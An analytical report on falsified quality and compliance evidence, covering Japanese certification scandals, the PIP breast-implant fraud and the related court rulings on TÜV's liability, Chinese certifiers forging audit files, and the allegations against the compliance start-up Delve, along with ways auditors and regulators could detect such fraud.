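An auditor could have exposed the false internal audit by asking either of the supposed auditors about it in private, which makes this case different from one where a laboratory has altered its data consistently. Several staff members knew that meetings and audits were not taking place. They had raised this with the division head but had not told the director or used the institute's whistleblowing channels. The committee did not examine whether JAB should have interviewed more people, but an auditor would clearly have had the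 power to do so.

Hardly anyone at the institute had a use for the accreditation. The institute had applied for it because it planned to move to the city of Fuchu, whose mayor wanted an outside assessment of the safety of the institute's high-containment laboratory. The move fell through, but the institute kept the accreditation and ran tests under the standard only to stay accredited. The committee suspected that the division head wanted to do as little of this unrewarding work as possible. This is the kind of ceremonial adoption Boiral described, and here it led directly to falsification.

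The laboratory had no ordinary test results under the standard, so the false documents did not distort any. The accreditation was apparently still in force when the committee reported, 355 days after the insider had spoken up, but the institute intended to give it up.

### The Hokkaido tunnel

In the Hokkaido Shinkansen case, an official from the client, the railway construction agency, caught an employee of the building consortium manipulating the water-content reading during a test for the Futatsumori Tunnel. The agency also uncovered the two earlier incidents and found nothing similar when it checked all its other contracts on the line, according to Jiji Press. It made the case public on 21 July 2026, 39 days after the test.

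Comparing documents would have helped little here because the instrument itself produced the false number. Kobe Steel planned to prevent falsification by recording test data automatically and having several people check whatever it could not automate. Automatic recording stops a technician from changing a result afterwards, but it would have stored the tunnel's false readings as genuine.

The earliest known incident was in early December 2025, and the client found the manipulation about six months later. The fraud at Aso took about five years to come out, and the fraud at the health institute took more than six. But the agency relied on a later investigation to find the earlier incidents, and there may have been others that nobody admitted. The employee manipulated the device even though an official was watching, and the official caught it because they understood the test well enough to see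 what was wrong.

### Detection and sanctions compared

In this table, disclosure means the first report or announcement with a known date. A dash means the organisations' announcements did not cover the point.

| Case | Duration of falsification | Who found or disclosed it | From disclosure to sanction | Sanction | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aso Concrete | About 5 years, perhaps longer | Whistleblower | 109 days | JIS withdrawn | None by early December 2026 |
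| Seibu Namakon | "Long period" | — | 62 days from the first audit | JIS withdrawn at three plants | — |
| Kobe Steel, Hatano | — | Company disclosed it | About 3 weeks for the first JIS withdrawal | JIS and ISO 9001 withdrawn | JIS for seamless tubes after 27 months |
| Kobe Steel, Moka | — | Company disclosed it | About 2 months | JIS suspended | After 19 months |
| Kobe Steel, Chofu | — | Company disclosed it | About 2 months | JIS suspended | After almost 27 months |
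| Mitsubishi Electric, Kamakura | — | Company disclosed it | 25 days | ISO 9001 suspended | — |
| Hitachi Zosen Marine Engine | — | — | — | ISO 9001 suspended | Still suspended after 116 days |
| National Institute of Health Sciences | Over 6 years | Whistleblower | — | — | Institute planned to give up its accreditation |
| Futatsumori Tunnel | At least 6 months | Client's official | No certificate involved | None from a certifier | Not applicable |

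The sanction times depend heavily on the starting date. Aso's 109 days begin with a private report to the parent company. GBRC took 20 days from the company's own statement of 20 October, slightly faster than Bureau Veritas at Mitsubishi Electric. Certifiers seem to act within weeks or a couple of months once a company has admitted the facts. Most of the delay comes earlier, while nobody outside the company knows about the falsification.

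There is no evidence that a routine audit first uncovered the fraud in any of these cases. One may have done so at Seibu Namakon or Hitachi Zosen Marine Engine, where the origin of the suspicion is unknown. The companies that made their own announcements may also have been alerted by a customer or an employee. Still, at Aso and Kobe Steel, the certifiers' extra audits came after the disclosure.

As far as is known, no certifier in these cases helped to produce false evidence. The company or its staff deceived the certifier, but it is unclear how hard that was. A certifier that only looks at paperwork has almost no chance of catching a reading falsified at the instrument. Inventing an internal audit that two colleagues could deny is much riskier, yet it worked for years, which suggests that the certification audits were not very thorough.

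### Frauds that never become public

These cases include only frauds that somebody exposed and somebody else published, and both steps depend on how the fraud came to light. The cases are therefore not enough to conclude that whistleblowers find fraud and routine audits don't.

Suppose 100 certified companies start falsifying records this year. Auditors notice 40 of them within months, record nonconformities and have them corrected, all in confidence. Whistleblowers expose another ten after several years, and nobody ever discovers the remaining 50. The public would hear only of the ten cases that whistleblowers exposed, although auditors had found four times as many. It would hear of the same ten if auditors had noticed none and the other 90 frauds had stayed hidden.

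These cases also cannot show how long falsification usually lasts. The published cases probably lasted longer than average, because a certifier may never publish anything about a fraud that an auditor stops in its first month. But a fraud that has run for 20 years and is still going is not counted. Investigators may also be unable to determine when a fraud began. At the health institute, the committee could not check some facts because the institute only had to keep certain documents for five years.

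Entries are also removed from the public record over time. LRQA lists a withdrawal for one year and a suspension only while it lasts. The oldest withdrawal on its list of 11 November 2024 dated from 24 November 2023 and was due to be removed within two weeks. The list doesn't include companies that return their certificates voluntarily, so anyone who wants to know about a voluntary return has to ask LRQA. A company that expects to lose its certificate therefore has a good reason to return it first.

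Press coverage is uneven too. Aso Concrete belongs to a business group with family ties to Taro Aso, the vice-president of the Liberal Democratic Party, and the opposition raised the case in parliament. GBRC recorded the suspension of the Kutchan plant in a short note on the plant's registration entry. A newspaper search would easily find the Aso Concrete case and miss the Kutchan one.

For the same reason, the number of Japanese cases does not show that falsification is more common in Japan than elsewhere. Certifiers in other countries may find just as much and publish less of it. Certifiers could make comparison easier by each publishing a yearly count of the falsified records they find, without naming clients, and with separate figures for routine audits, special audits and tips from insiders.

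## The PIP breast-implant fraud and the duty to make unannounced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for more than seven years while a large German company certified its quality system. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, about 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants. Thousands of them sued the certifier, so judges had to decide whether it should have noticed the fraud. The public notices in the Japanese cases leave that question open.

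### How PIP passed its audits

Breast implants need a CE mark before a company can sell them in the EU. Under the 1993 directive on medical devices, PIP could apply the mark itself once a certifier had approved its quality system and, from 2004, the design of the implant. Governments appoint these certifiers, called notified bodies in EU law, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland (separate from the TÜV Nord group mentioned earlier), which first approved its quality system in October 1997.

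The approved design used a silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier. French criminal investigators established that PIP began using a different gel in October 2002, the same month TÜV renewed its approval. *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, describes the substitute as industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the human body.

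TÜV announced its audits in advance. Before each one, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid all traces of the unapproved one. It did the same before inspections by the French authorities. An auditor who watched the production line would therefore have seen the correct process, which PIP was running because of the audit.

TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP-Brustimplantate* (2023) that PIP gave its auditors complete files, including batch records and production instructions, which showed only the approved gel. PIP also deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computerised records. An auditor would probably have found nothing wrong, however many implants he traced back through the batch records.

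However, PIP did not falsify its records of buying the approved gel. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by France's highest civil court, these purchases fell sharply from 2002 and PIP bought none in 2004. It made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. If each implant held 300 grams of gel, PIP would have needed about six tonnes.

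TÜV argued that this comparison was far more complicated than it sounds. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to separate the orders for each gel, work out how much each product needed and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. This objection is reasonable if the auditor is looking for a 5% discrepancy, but much weaker when purchases are zero. To make that year's implants from stock, PIP would have needed roughly as much gel as it had used in the previous three years, and an auditor could have asked to see that stock. The French judges added that asking NuSil how much it had delivered would have confirmed the substitution.

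### The inspection of March 2010

France's regulator for medicines and medical devices, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. It found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the approved file. By then the fraud had lasted almost seven and a half years.

Injuries had given little warning for most of that time. TÜV relied on an official French report that put the cumulative rupture rate at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, about average for silicone implants. The regulator noticed an increase only at the end of 2009, a few months before the inspection. Rupture reports are a slow way to discover a bad material because it has to fail inside patients first.

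PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates after the fraud became public, then revoked them. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison, partly for defrauding TÜV.

PIP was insolvent and victims had few others to sue, though the certifier was still solvent. PIP's liability insurance limited cover by territory. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that victims could not use the EU's ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit, according to its press release *Das allgemeine Verbot der Diskriminierung aus Gründen der Staatsangehörigkeit*.

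### What the EU court decided in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and removed after the French discovery. She sued TÜV in Germany, and the Bundesgerichtshof asked the Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required of a certifier. The Court answered in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer is primarily responsible for making sure that the device meets the directive's requirements.
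2. The certifier must audit the quality system, examine the design and carry out regular inspections. The directive says only that it "may" also visit unannounced.
3. The certifier therefore has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records.
4. It must, however, be able to determine whether its certificate can remain in force. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, it has to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
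5. The certifier's work is meant to protect patients as well as to serve the manufacturer. But the directive does not itself settle whether a patient can claim damages from a careless certifier. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Defective medical devices*, a note for lawyers, point out that the Court left this to national law.

The third and fourth steps fit together awkwardly. At PIP, the best evidence of non-compliance was in the purchasing records, which a certifier had no general duty to check until it already had evidence of non-compliance. Read strictly, the ruling protects a certifier that looks at very little. The Court also did not say how strong the evidence must be, or whether it includes something the auditor had in front of him but failed to notice. Both gaps mattered a great deal in the national courts.

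### The German cases

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017. It was bound by the lower court's finding that TÜV had not breached its duties, and it left open whether a careless certifier would owe a patient anything.

The same court answered that question in February 2020. A health insurer had claimed 50,287.15 euros from TÜV for operations on 26 women. The lower courts had rejected the claim without examining whether TÜV had been careless, because they thought a certifier had no duties towards patients.

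The Bundesgerichtshof agreed that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV, because PIP had signed it to gain access to the market, not to protect patients. Patients never saw TÜV's work and had no reason to treat the CE mark as a special seal of quality. But the court decided that a careless certifier could be liable in tort, the law of wrongs outside contract, because the certification rules exist partly to protect patients' health.

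The court's argument about incentives is relevant well beyond medical devices. A certifier that is too strict risks a breach-of-contract claim from the manufacturer, but one that is too lax would face no comparable risk if patients could not sue. The court also noted that certification replaces approval by a public authority, and that a German authority could have to pay damages for carelessly approving a medicine. It saw no good reason to exempt a private body doing similar work from liability.

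The case went back to Nuremberg, where judges had to examine whether TÜV had done anything wrong. TÜV announced in November 2023 that the last claim then pending in Germany had failed. It counted more than 240 German decisions in its favour, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, and said that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. The insurer's case presumably ended without an award too. TÜV's announcement cites the 2017 judgment in its favour but does not mention the 2020 one, under which a patient with better evidence of carelessness could still have won.

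### The French cases

French courts disagreed for a decade about whether TÜV was liable. In November 2013, the commercial court in Toulon found it liable to about 1,700 women and several distributors, and TÜV paid 5.8 million euros in provisional compensation. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence decided in July 2015 that TÜV had done nothing wrong, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

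Three appeal courts then ruled on TÜV's liability within about four months in 2021. The Versailles court cleared TÜV in January. In February, the Aix court heard a different group of claims and found TÜV liable, which it described as the first such finding by an appeal court (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). In May, the Paris court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010.

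On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of fault against TÜV in the Aix and Paris cases. The Aix finding was based mainly on missing gel purchases. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits from November 2004, and some told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The appeal judges called the absence of purchases an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

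In the Paris case, reported in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the judges also relied on faults that the auditors themselves had repeatedly recorded in sterilisation, incident monitoring and complaint handling. TÜV answered that PIP had corrected each fault and that none of them concerned the gel. This objection has some merit, since poor sterilisation is weak evidence of what is inside an implant. The purchasing records were much stronger evidence, and the judgment would probably be less persuasive without them.

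TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company that supplied the auditors, was also liable. The Paris judges found that its auditors had played down the faults they recorded and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The company had dealt with PIP since 1997 and had grown closer to it over the years, even setting the certifier's fee. ISO warns of this kind of familiarity. The judges described carelessness and excessive closeness to PIP, but did not find that the auditors knew about the industrial gel.

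The Cour de cassation overturned the dates in both cases. The Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud started. The Paris judges had started its liability in September 2006, which was too late because the gap in purchases was visible before then. These dates determine who can claim compensation. A woman who received her implants in 2003 may have been a victim of the same fraud, but a better audit in November 2004 could not have prevented her operation.

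The court confirmed that women and distributors outside the EU could also claim, because users there had trusted the CE mark too. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from January and June 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

Courts have only just begun to make final awards. On 29 January 2026 the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between 6,000 and 47,000 euros each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. All but 30 were British. The women's lawyer expects more decisions over the next two years.

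One French lawyer has said he represents 20,000 women. If each received the lowest of these awards, the total would be 120 million euros, about 5% of the 2.3 billion euros in revenue that TÜV Rheinland reported for 2023. That would be a significant expense even for a certifier of that size. But the company would be paying it more than 15 years after the fraud came to light, when most of the people who planned the audits have probably left those jobs.

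### Why the two countries reached different results

Courts in both countries followed *Schmitt*, and since 2020 both have accepted that a certifier can owe damages to patients. They differed mainly on whether TÜV had evidence that should have alarmed it. Any greater strictness towards certifiers in French law explains little of the difference in their rulings.

TÜV argued that only facts it knew could count as evidence. The French judges also counted an anomaly that a competent auditor would have noticed in records he had already opened. This largely removes the circular problem in *Schmitt*, at least for an auditor who looks at purchasing. It may also discourage certifiers from opening purchasing records, since one that never opens them is harder to accuse of misreading them. A court could still object that skipping such a basic step was itself careless.

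The courts may also have had different facts available. The French judges used the criminal investigation, including its interviews with auditors. Schmitt lost at first instance in March 2013, nine months before the criminal court convicted Mas, and the court hearing the later German appeal had to accept the findings already made. This difference cannot explain all of the German decisions, many of which must have come later, or why the Versailles court cleared TÜV in 2021.

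TÜV's broader defence is that uncovering fraud is not a certifier's task. The French decisions don't quite contradict this. A criminal court punished PIP for deceiving TÜV, but French judges also considered TÜV careless. A company's deceit does not excuse its certifier's carelessness if ordinary checks would have revealed the problem.

### Would a surprise visit have worked?

The French judges were confident that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the drums of industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV called this mere assertion. It argued that an unannounced visit is not a search and covers only the matter that prompted it, and that nothing had pointed to the gel.

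The judges' view is more convincing because PIP had to prepare its deception before each audit by changing the production line and removing the drums, whereas a false payroll is ready on any day. Even on an unannounced visit, the auditor would have had to walk through the stores and production rooms, because the batch records would have looked the same as before.

### The new European rules

In September 2013, before the *Schmitt* ruling, the European Commission recommended that certifiers of medical devices make unannounced visits at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices or where they had grounds for suspicion. It also recommended that at least two auditors spend at least a day on site and check a recently made product. The recommendation was not binding, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*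 reported that the ruling had made it less clear whether such visits were necessary.

The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, made unannounced visits compulsory for manufacturers certified under its Annex IX, which covers the quality system. The certifier must plan the visits and keep the plan from the manufacturer.

| | 1993 directive | 2013 recommendation | 2017 regulation, Annex IX |
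|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Allowed | At least every three years | At least every five years |
| Product tests | Allowed during an unannounced visit | A recent sample, preferably from the production line | A sample from production, from the market or both |
| Comparing purchased materials with output | Only if there is evidence of non-compliance, according to *Schmitt* | Recommended for crucial materials | Required for the highest-risk devices "where appropriate" |
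| Legal force | Binding | Not binding | Binding |

ISO's general rulebook for certifiers also allows visits at short notice but sets no such schedule. The regulation also requires certifiers to rotate their auditors. As a rule, a lead auditor may not attend the same manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row, which addresses the kind of closeness the Paris judges criticised.

PIP's fraud lasted long enough that even a five-year schedule would have led to at least one surprise visit, and a three-year schedule to at least two, but many frauds are shorter. If visits came exactly five years apart and a company started cheating at a random time, it would have an average of two and a half years before the next visit, during which patients would receive its products.

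It is uncertain how much more unannounced audits find than announced ones. The PIP judgments concern what one visit would have found at one company whose fraud was already known, so they can't show how often unannounced visits would detect fraud at other factories. Surprise made little difference in the supply-chain audits described earlier, but unannounced European device audits may find more because the auditors also test products. In a fair comparison, certifiers would visit similar factories with and without notice and perform the same tests at both.

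### Cost and capacity

An unannounced visit by two auditors for one day every five years takes less than half an auditor-day per year for each manufacturer, and certifiers can combine it with a regular surveillance audit. The larger costs come from laboratory tests, which may destroy expensive devices, and from wasted journeys, since a small company might make a particular implant for only a few weeks a year. Auditors who need a visa to visit a factory abroad also cannot easily arrive unannounced.

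The shortage of qualified certifiers is a more serious problem. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for moving older devices to the new rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, partly because certifiers could not handle the work in time. An implant specialist who spends a day on a surprise visit can't use that day to work for a manufacturer waiting for a certificate. Delays can also harm patients if a useful device disappears from the market.

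This is a strong argument for making unannounced visits where they are most likely to matter. The purchasing check does not require one, and an auditor at PIP could have done it with records he already had open. But it would have worked there only because PIP failed to falsify one set of records. A more careful forger could keep buying the approved gel and quietly resell it, and then only a test of the implants would reveal the substitution.

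## False evidence supplied by certifiers and compliance firms

PIP had to hide its drums of gel before an auditor's visit, but a company doesn't need to hide evidence if the auditor never visits or signs whatever he receives. In September 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation published six cases against certifiers, and in two of them the certifier had forged the audit files itself.

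### Six certifiers in China

Beijing Haihang Shidai Certification Centre received the heaviest penalty. According to CCTV News's *Cut Off the Black Industry Chain of False Certification!* (2026), it skipped required site visits, forged audit files and issued false conclusions. It also worked in fields it was not approved for, cut audits short and left certificates in force at companies that no longer met the standard. The Beijing regulator confiscated its unlawful income of 4,180,900 yuan, fined it 311,000 yuan and revoked its approval to operate.

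At the Chinese average of about 13,000 yuan in revenue per certificate, 4.18 million yuan is a year's income from roughly 320 certificates. That sum covers all of the certifier's violations, so the number of forged audits may be much smaller. Still, the sum is too large to attribute to one auditor's laziness.

In Shenzhen, the lead auditor for a certifier called Pinzhixin left a surveillance audit before the team had finished inspecting key sites. Pinzhixin forged meeting records to cover this up and reported false data to the regulator's online platform. Once officials were investigating, it altered the platform's historical data to invent a follow-up audit, forged resignation papers and changed its own files. The Guangdong regulator revoked Pinzhixin's approval.

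In this table, a dash means that the regulator announced nothing under that heading.

| Place | Main violation | Unlawful income (yuan) | Fine (yuan) | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Skipped site visits and forged files | 4,180,900 | 311,000 | Lost its approval |
| Shenzhen | Forged files to hide an unfinished audit | — | — | Lost its approval |
| Shanghai | Kept power-bank certificates in force despite failings at the factory | 77,600 | 200,000 | Lost its designation for power banks and lithium batteries |
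| Henan | Worked outside its approved fields and sent unqualified teams | 115,139 | 100,000 | 30 certificates withdrawn |
| Shanxi | Cut audit time and held a first-stage audit off site without a valid reason | 5,000 | 70,000 | — |
| Jiangxi | Accepted a promise in place of a missing test report | 2,100 | 70,000 | — |

The regulators did not accuse the last four certifiers of forging evidence. Their violations are closer to carelessness, though some look deliberate. The Shanxi certifier justified its shorter audit by saying the team was experienced and therefore efficient. When a cable-industry client in Jiangxi could not produce an outside test report for its product, the certifier accepted a letter of commitment instead. It also recorded missing environmental-impact papers as a suggestion for improvement.

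The fines varied widely relative to earnings. The Jiangxi certifier paid 33 times what it had earned, while the Beijing fine was about 7% of the unlawful income. If confiscation and a 7% fine were the only penalties, a certifier would expect to profit from forgery unless it thought its chance of being caught was above 93%. Losing its approval is a much stronger deterrent because it ends the business.

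Regulators caught four of the six certifiers, including both forgers, through random inspections. Under China's "double random" system, the regulator chooses both the firms and the inspectors at random and publishes the results. The national regulator found the Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen cases this way, and Shanxi's regulator found the case there in a random check of certificates. In Jiangxi, county officials started with a certified company and worked back to its certifier.

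A random check does not depend on an employee who is willing to talk, as the exposure of Aso Concrete did. But these six cases were also published, so they don't show how many forgers the inspectors missed. It is also unclear how the inspectors recognised the invented visits in Beijing. A forger has to account for the train tickets, hotel bills and entry in the client's visitor log that a real visit normally leaves.

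The clients' role in the Beijing case is also unclear. A company would notice that no auditor had come, but a manager new to certification might believe that the certifier can do the whole audit from documents.

### What happens to the clients' certificates

The regulator did not announce what happened to the Beijing certifier's clients, but the Henan case gives some idea of the possible outcomes. The Henan certifier had issued 23 certificates in fields for which it had no approval, and clients lost 21 of them. It had issued another 28 after audits by unqualified teams. Clients lost nine of these and kept the other 19 after supplementary audits.

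A supplementary audit makes sense if somebody has already done most of the work. A client that nobody visited needs a complete audit from another certifier, because its own can no longer operate. Honest clients would pay much of the cost.

An older case in Dubai left far more certificates in doubt. Two undercover reporters posing as directors of a fictitious electrical firm bought an ISO 9001 certificate from a certifier called Bureau of Assessment Services. According to Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance*, the local accreditor withdrew the certifier's accreditation less than three months after their story appeared. Some of the certifier's other clients had presumably passed a genuine audit, but their certificates looked just like the one the reporters bought.

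### The accusations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to companies preparing for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. The software gathers a client's evidence, which an outside firm should then judge independently. Delve itself is neither an accounting firm nor a certifier. It raised $32 million in July 2025.

In the article *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver, an anonymous former client who had compared notes with others, accuses the company Delve of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, noted on 21 May that the accusations were unproven. No court, regulator or accreditor is known to have upheld them since.

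In December 2025 an anonymous emailer told several hundred Delve clients that anyone could open a company spreadsheet with links to their confidential reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but called the email's claims false. DeepDelver's article relies heavily on those drafts.

DeepDelver alleges that Delve's software offered clients invented evidence that they only had to accept: ready-made minutes for board meetings, ten default risks for their risk assessment, and prepared responses to three imaginary security incidents. Delve itself allegedly marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for some employees who had done nothing.

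A client that dates and approves such minutes has falsified a record, whoever wrote the text. DeepDelver admits in the article that their own company did this with minutes of a meeting that never took place, and that it kept quiet after false answers had gone to a prospective customer. If the account is accurate, some clients were deceived about the quality of the audit but knew that their evidence was false.

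The claim about auditors is more serious. An accountant has to design the tests for a SOC 2 report and draw conclusions from the results. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's drafts contained the tests, results and final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its business. One draft, apparently made while somebody was testing the system, contained an auditor's report on a company called "g".

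The article's best-known figure comes from DeepDelver's count, which shows that 493 drafts contained a particular sentence about endpoint security. Chio goes further than this count in writing that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The article does also allege that the rest of the text was the same apart from a few client details, and it names one company that had written its own description.

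Of these drafts, 259 were Type II reports, which cover tests over a period. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred, and all omitted the same word from that sentence. Each also stated that the client had made no significant staff changes and lost no customers during the period.

DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went to one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that these firms signed without a real examination. The alleged prices are consistent with this. Delve reportedly cut its offer to the author's company from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have covered only $30 an hour. Low prices were a warning sign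 in Gujarat too, but they do not prove that an auditor invented anything.

At least one auditor seems to have done its own work. The report on Lovable, an AI start-up, contained tests specific to that company, but DeepDelver says the auditor's evidence included the standard board minutes, and assumes that Delve had misled the auditor. If so, this auditor believed the same false document that gave others an excuse not to investigate.

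### Delve's answer

Delve denies the accusations and says that independent, licensed audit firms collect the evidence from its platform and issue the reports and certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve describes the pre-filled evidence as standard templates and says clients can choose their own auditor. The Tech (2026), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that Kaushik told clients and the public that the anonymous posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

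The template explanation is plausible for much of the text, since companies preparing for the same report need similar controls and an auditor has no reason to describe a password rule in 200 different ways. The explanation is much less convincing for the test results, which should depend on what the auditor found. The fact that other firms signed the reports also doesn't answer the claim that Delve wrote them.

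A better defence would be that the drafts were only a starting point, which auditors corrected after doing their tests. DeepDelver says Delve used this argument with a client. According to the article, however, several clients' published final reports had the same text as the drafts, except for the signature. The auditors' working papers could settle the matter. Dated tests of each client's systems would show that the drafts were merely a bad habit, but if there are no such records, the central accusation is probably true.

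### What followed

Delve lost the backing of the start-up investor Y Combinator. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". The company also offered its clients free re-audits and penetration tests. These could help clients with a real security programme but would not make a false earlier report true.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that left Delve. In TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*, Context AI said it had moved to a rival platform and hired a new audit firm. Hackers had used Context AI to break into the cloud company Vercel, but the break-in is weak evidence about Delve, because companies with honest audits get hacked too.

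TechInformed reports that LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, had advertised both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on its website. In Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta*, the chief executive announced that the company would renew both. LiteLLM later declared the recertification complete in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, but mentioned only the SOC 2 report. The company may have renewed the ISO certificate separately, or it may have decided that customers cared less about it.

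The main response concerning the audit firms has come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC reports. In an undated notice, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a "compliance vendor". The notice does not name the vendor, though the description fits Delve. The AICPA can discipline its members and refer unlicensed firms to state authorities, but it has not announced an outcome.

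AICPA's system does not cover ISO 27001 certificates, and it is unclear whether the accusations have led any certifier to withdraw one or any accreditor to act. A customer given a certificate by a former Delve client would have to ask who issued it and whether the auditor can show what they examined.

### Why hundreds of reports showed more than one

A customer who reads that a small software firm had no security incidents in three months has no reason for suspicion. If 95% of such firms truly have none, the statement appears in 95% of honest reports and in every report copied from a template. A customer can barely tell the two apart from a single report, because the statement is only about 1.05 times as likely to appear in a copied report as in an honest one.

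With 259 reports, however, the chance that no firm had an incident is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000, if the firms are independent and each has a 95% chance of having none. Even if 99% of firms have no incidents, that chance is only 7%. The claim that no firm lost a customer is even harder to believe. If 90% of firms keep all their customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did is about one in 700 billion.

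The calculation and the missing word both support the conclusion that the sentences came from a template. They cannot show that the final reports were fraudulent, since an auditor might have meant to check the template's text. The drafts without any client information are better evidence of fraud, because no auditor could have tested a company that had not yet described its systems.

SOC 2 reports are confidential, so each customer normally sees only the one it asked for. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article for lawyers, advises readers to be curious when dozens of organisations report zero incidents. The advice is sound, but few readers have dozens of reports to compare, and in the Delve case the comparison was possible only because of a leak.

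### What reviewers and registers could catch

In peer review, an accountant from outside an accounting firm examines a sample of the firm's work. In May 2026 the AICPA warned these reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees signs of high risk, such as an implausibly short timetable, may select about five engagements led by different partners and check whether their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical.

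Checking five files is enough to detect copying if a firm copies all of its reports. If it copies half of them, a random five will include at least two copies 81% of the time, but only 8% of the time if it copies 10%. A computer could compare all of a firm's reports at little extra cost, which would remove the risk of missing copies because the sample is small.

Accreditors could do the same with certifiers' audit reports. Checking only for shared wording would produce many false alarms, since standards prescribe much of it. Accreditors would learn more by comparing details that should differ between clients, such as the names of the people interviewed, the records sampled and the nonconformities. They could also look for auditors recorded at two distant sites on the same day.

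A forger could respond by having a language model reword each report, which would defeat a simple text comparison. It is harder to invent a realistic pattern of facts across hundreds of clients, some of which would be expected to have had incidents or failed tests. Comparing reports is of little use when a single company deceives a diligent certifier, because its false records need not resemble anyone else's.

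A public database of certificates would help expose forgeries sooner. In May 2020 ANAB published a notice about two ISO 9001 certificates in the name of a valve company in Calgary. Both carried the name of an accredited certifier that had issued neither. By then the first was just reaching the end of its supposed three-year validity.

A database would not flag a genuine certificate based on a forged audit, but it might reveal implausible volumes. If a certifier with four auditors issued 1,000 certificates in a year, an accreditor should ask how it did the work. The public can already make some checks of this kind on accountants. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, searched 24,041 peer-review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. He works for Secureframe, a competitor of Delve, but anyone can check the records.

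The Shenzhen case shows that a database also needs protection from the people who supply its data. Pinzhixin changed old entries to make it look as if an audit had taken place when it had not. A system that keeps every earlier version would make this kind of forgery much easier to prove.

### Evidence collected by software

Delve marketed its product as automated, but most of the accusations against it concern forms and templates. DeepDelver alleges that only 14 of Delve's connections to other software fetched any data, and that more than 100 others were places to upload screenshots. If this is true, the case is a poor test of how reliable automated evidence is.

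Genuine automation, with software reading settings directly from a company's cloud account, can check every computer every day, while an auditor might look at 20 once a year. The data also come from the cloud provider, so the client would find them harder to alter than a spreadsheet. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, by the accounting firm Boulay, accepts that such platforms reduce the administrative burden. That could prevent some of the last-minute form-filling that ceremonial adoption encourages.

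Compliance software can only collect evidence that a computer can observe, such as whether a laptop's disk is encrypted. A person has to record whether the directors discussed a risk. If a platform offers finished minutes that the client can accept with a button, making a false record is quicker than writing a true one. The client also decides which systems to connect, so the software won't detect failures on a server that the client leaves out.

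Automation can also make auditors less careful. Carl Mayes, who is responsible for ethics and firm quality at the AICPA, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms rely too heavily on automated platforms and do not apply their own judgement. An error in a shared platform can affect every company that uses it, not just one auditor's clients.

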